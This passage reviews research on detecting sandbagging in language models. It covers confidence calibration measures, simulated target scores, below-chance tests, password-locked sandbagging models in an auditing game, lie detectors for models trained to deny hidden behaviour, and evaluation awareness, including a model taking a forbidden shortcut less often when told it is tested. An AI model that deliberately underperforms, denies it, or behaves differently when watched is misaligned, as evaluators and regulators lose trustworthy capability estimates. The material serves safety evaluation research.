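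This is broader than statistical calibration, and the card gives no type 2 AUROC or similar measure for it. The judgment rests on what a few people noticed. The assessment of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has the same weakness. Its finding that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came from exercises with 16 participants per scenario. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably didn't cross the threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

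If developers are going to treat a model's poor self-knowledge as reassuring, they need to measure it regularly. They could ask the model to estimate its chance of success before and after each task they already run, which would take almost no extra work. One model would give too few results for stable estimates, but developers could pool results by subject across several models and look for a trend. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could do the same. Black, who worked with Barkan on both studies, is at the institute.

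## Evidence on detecting sandbagging

The calculations for dangerous-capability evaluations assumed that a model performs as well as it can and reports its confidence honestly. A sandbagging model deliberately scores below its ability and may also misreport its confidence.

### Why confidence measures can't detect deception

Meta-d′, the M-ratio and the type 2 AUROC all measure how well a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers, and a sandbagging model controls both. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 answers and rates its confidence as an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 69%, and its meta-d′ and M-ratio are both 1, so an honest but weaker model could produce the same data.

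The AUROC can go up or down, depending on what the model chooses to fail. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 tasks. When it tries its best, it reports high confidence on 50 of those 70 and on 10 of the 30 it gets wrong:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tries its best | 70% | 0.69 |
| Fails 30 tasks it was sure of and reports low confidence on them | 40% | 0.67 |
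| Fails the same 30 and reports high confidence on them | 40% | 0.42 |
| Fails the 20 solvable tasks it was unsure of and reports low confidence on them | 50% | 0.90 |

In the second row, the AUROC barely changes although the model has deliberately lost almost half its score. In the last row, sandbagging makes the model look much better at judging itself. Only the third row looks odd, but an honest model can also have an AUROC below 0.5 if a marking program rejects many of its confident right answers.

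A gap between a model's predicted and actual scores is also weak evidence of sandbagging, because overconfidence produces the same gap, as it did on the coding tasks. A shift in the criterion isn't a reliable sign either, since models also shift it when a prompt describes one answer as risky.

To detect sandbagging, evaluators need something that the model can't easily control. One candidate is the model's ignorance of how well it would do if it tried.

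### How overconfidence could spoil a target score

A sandbagging model might target a particular score, low enough to stay under a regulatory threshold but high enough to be believable. To hit that score, it has to know which questions it can answer, or at least how many.

Barkan and colleagues simulated this with the short coding tasks. No model actually sandbagged. The researchers took each model's stated chance of success on each task, along with its recorded results, and calculated the score it would get if it failed some tasks on purpose to reach a target. When a model sees one question at a time, it can aim for the same chance of a right answer on each. It then makes a real attempt with this probability:

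P(real attempt) = target score ÷ estimated chance of success

Suppose a model rates its chance of solving each question at 90%, solves only 50% when it tries, and aims for a score of 35%. It makes a real attempt on 0.35 ÷ 0.90 = 39% of the questions and deliberately fails the rest. Only half of its real attempts succeed, so it scores about 19%. With 60% confidence it would score 29%, and with 50% confidence it would score the intended 35%.

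All the models in the simulation fell well short of the target, which Barkan and colleagues set at GPT-4.1's score. They assumed that a score below Llama Scout's, the lowest of any model they tested, would trigger an alert. Every model, including Claude Opus 4, would have triggered it. The researchers also gave each model a target of 70% of its own true score, the same proportion as in the example. Newer and more capable Claude models tended to get closer to the target, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

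In a second version of the simulation, the model knows the whole test in advance and fails the questions it is least confident about. We can compare the two versions for three hypothetical models that can each solve 50 of 100 questions and aim for 35%:

| The model's confidence | Score if it knows the whole test | Score if it sees one question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 19% | 19% |
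| 50% on every question | 35% | 35% |
| 100% on the 50 it can solve, 0% on the rest | 35% | 17.5% |

The second model can't distinguish between questions, but it hits the target in both versions because its confidence is well calibrated. The third model has perfect self-knowledge but falls short when it sees one question at a time, because it aims for a 35% chance of success on every question, which is impossible on the 50 it can't solve. A shortfall in that version therefore doesn't necessarily come from overconfidence.

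The shortfall also disappears on a benchmark that the model can fully solve, because a model that is certain it will answer every question correctly is then right. Barkan and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues in which models came fairly close to a target score on questions that all of them could answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators base thresholds on benchmarks with many questions beyond the model's ability. Better-calibrated models would still show less of a shortfall on any benchmark.

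Even a large shortfall from the target score raises suspicion only if the evaluator has a reason to expect a higher score, such as the results of a smaller model or an earlier version. An evaluator who sees a score of 19% doesn't know that the model's target was 35% or that it could have reached 50%. Without a reason to expect more, the evaluator may be falsely reassured, because the model looks even less capable than it would have at its target score.

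### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating memory loss or another impairment. One of their tools is the symptom validity test, in which the patient answers a series of questions by choosing from a fixed set of options, usually two. With two options, a patient who really can't remember will guess and get about half right. A patient who scores well below half probably recognises the right answers and is avoiding them.

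On 100 two-choice questions, the probability of a low score by guessing alone is:

| Correct answers | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|
| 45 or fewer | 18% |
| 40 or fewer | 2.8% |
| 35 or fewer | 0.2% |
| 30 or fewer | 0.004% |

A score of 40 or lower therefore suggests that the person is avoiding answers they know. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and getting 40% right with no preference for either option gives a d′ of −0.51. A negative d′ means that the person has some information about the right answer but uses it to pick the wrong one.

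A 3% probability isn't conclusive, especially when evaluators run many tests. If 30 honest models guessed every answer on such a test, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one would get 40 or fewer right. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by asking more questions or setting a lower cutoff.

Missed cases are a bigger problem. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) notes that people who fake an impairment rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine this sign with other tests. A model that could get 90% of two-choice questions right but wants to seem mediocre might aim for 60%, which a test for below-chance scores would not flag.

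### What small models do when told to underperform

Cacioli tried the method on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They answered 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. One prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Another, which Cacioli used on about a third of the questions, told them to choose the option least likely to be correct. Averaged over the four subjects, their accuracy was:

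| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |

Cacioli decided in advance that the method would be worth pursuing if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance when the model was prompted to underperform. None did, and the lowest was Llama's 15.6% in law.

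Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to underperform, although the last column shows that they were able to avoid right answers. They gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

Llama followed the instruction to underperform mostly by favoring certain letters. It picked E on 32% of the questions and F on 26%, regardless of which answer was correct. A model that always picked E would get about 10% right, the same as by guessing, so this strategy doesn't push accuracy below chance. On physics questions where E was correct, Llama's accuracy was even 33 points higher when it was told to underperform than when it wasn't.

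The preference for E and F could have come from how the question writers arranged the options. To check, Cacioli repeated the experiment in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), this time also rotating the ten options by a random number of places. Told to underperform, Llama chose E on 51% of questions in the original order and on 50% after rotation. With the rotated options, it got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and only 4% when it was at A. Llama was clearly favouring certain positions rather than the content of the options.

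The result was less clear for individual questions. Llama chose the same letter before and after rotation on 37% of them, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for a position-based strategy. On 20%, it chose the same answer in its new position, and on the other 43% it did neither. Llama's overall preference for the middle letters was stable, but the questions on which it chose E depended partly on their content.

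Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its answers across the letter options. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, Llama scored 0.97 when trying and 0.68 when told to underperform. The check is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals. But so far it has worked on only one small model, which was following an explicit instruction, and nobody has measured how often it would raise false alarms. Llama's share of E answers also rose from 32% in the first study to 51% in the second, although the questions were the same and neither study used random sampling, so some difference in the set-up may have affected the result. More capable models may also choose wrong answers by their content, which would leave no unusual pattern of letters.

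### A contest between sandbaggers and auditors

The most realistic test of detection methods so far comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models and the tasks on which they sandbagged.

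The red team trained the two sandbagging models to underperform unless the input contained a hidden password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the models still had the ability. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to see whether the blue team would mistake these for sandbagging.

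In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study the models but not train them. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them as well. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
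| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would give 2.5 right verdicts on average. After the first phase, it said Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Its one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, because it gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges but 92% for reasoning tasks on which Oak was doing its best.

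Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had for comparison and knew to be honest. The red team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Anyone who treats a surprisingly low score as a sign of sandbagging, as in the simulated alert, could make the same error.

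No method separated the sandbagging models from the honest ones reliably:

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' responses | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little improvement | 8-point improvement on hacking | Some improved as much or more |
| Probes for deception in the activations | Clear warning | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
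| Training on one solved example of the same task | Large improvements | About 35 points on hacking, found after the game | Some improved too |
| Training on a different task | Large improvements | Almost none on hacking | The comparison model improved too |
| Training to stop refusing requests | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The most effective method was training on a single solved example. For each task, the blue team took a stronger model's correct solution to one question, repeatedly trained the suspect model on it, and retested the model. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, so it failed to detect Oak.

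Improvement after training doesn't prove sandbagging. An honest model may improve because the example teaches it the format or a better approach. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions this way. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same moves, so they could copy the winning game. Oak's gain from training also overstated its sandbagging, since the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

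Removing sandbagging may therefore be easier than detecting it. Removal is often enough for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored badly before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. The training requires permission to train the model and a correct solution to the task, which may not exist for open-ended research. Training on one task may also leave sandbagging on another untouched, as it did with Oak.

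These results come from one blue team and a handful of models, which is too few to estimate how often each method would succeed in general. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the honest ones. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock through training than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. On the other hand, Cedar and Oak did not need to reason their way to sandbagging, and a model that had to might reveal this in its written reasoning.

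The blue team didn't use confidence ratings either. Taylor and colleagues list models' self-evaluations among the methods they did not investigate, so it is unknown whether such ratings would have helped.

### Asking models whether they sandbag

The blue team also tried to get the models to incriminate themselves, but the sandbagging models did so no more often than the honest ones.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging and related behaviour to ten models. Five were ordinary models, and researchers had trained the other five, including Cedar and Oak, to sandbag. Some of the ordinary models confessed to things they didn't do:

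| Ordinary model | False confessions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 of 11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0 of 11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 of 11 |

All five sandbagging models said yes when asked whether they were trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations, but so did both of the ordinary Llama models. The red team had made Cedar and Oak from the larger Llama model, so their answers might only repeat what that model would have said.

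The rest of Oak's answers support this suspicion. It made two true confessions, the second about sandbagging on hacking-style tasks, but the original Llama gave the same answers to both questions. Cedar admitted to two of the six things that were true of it and to two of the five that weren't. Only one of its true confessions differed from the original Llama's answers. Cedar said that a secret password changes its behaviour, which the original Llama denied. But when asked in another question whether a password changes its sandbagging on evaluations, Cedar said no.

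Such a model may deny sandbagging without lying. Taylor and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both suspect that models like Cedar may underperform by reflex, without representing what they do as sandbagging. If so, direct questions wouldn't reveal the sandbagging, because the model has no knowledge of it to report.

To study real lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models that showed in their written reasoning that they knew about their hidden behaviour, but denied it in their replies. Two of these models underperformed on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. On new mathematics questions, these two reasoned about sandbagging 94% of the time on average.

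The researchers then tested four lie detectors. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so 0.5 is chance. These are median scores for models that lied because a prompt told them to and for the 13 that learned to lie in training:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
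| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second detector asks the model whether it lied, but uses the activations behind its yes or no instead of the reply. It kept some of its accuracy on trained lies, which suggests that a model's activations can contain information missing from its reply. The fourth detector, another language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only those responses from the trained models whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden knowledge. The scores cover several kinds of hidden behaviour, so they aren't accuracy rates for sandbagging alone.

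Newer models may make fewer false confessions. When Cooney and colleagues asked about other hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 18% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 3% for two recent Qwen models. Fewer false confessions would make a confession more informative, but wouldn't help detect a model that knows it is sandbagging and denies it.

### Models that recognise a test

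A model that sandbags only on evaluations has to recognise when it is being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness in its models by looking at their internal activations during simulated conversations and tasks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of these transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by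 how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model behaved very differently when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author describes these results as very tentative.

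This experiment concerns cheating, not sandbagging, and the model behaved better when it was told about the test. But if a model's belief that it is being tested can change how often it cheats, that belief might also change its scores or stated confidence. Calibration measured during an evaluation might then not apply to ordinary use. Researchers could check by presenting the same questions both as a capability test and as ordinary work, then comparing accuracy and confidence. A lower score on the test version would be a reason to investigate. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.
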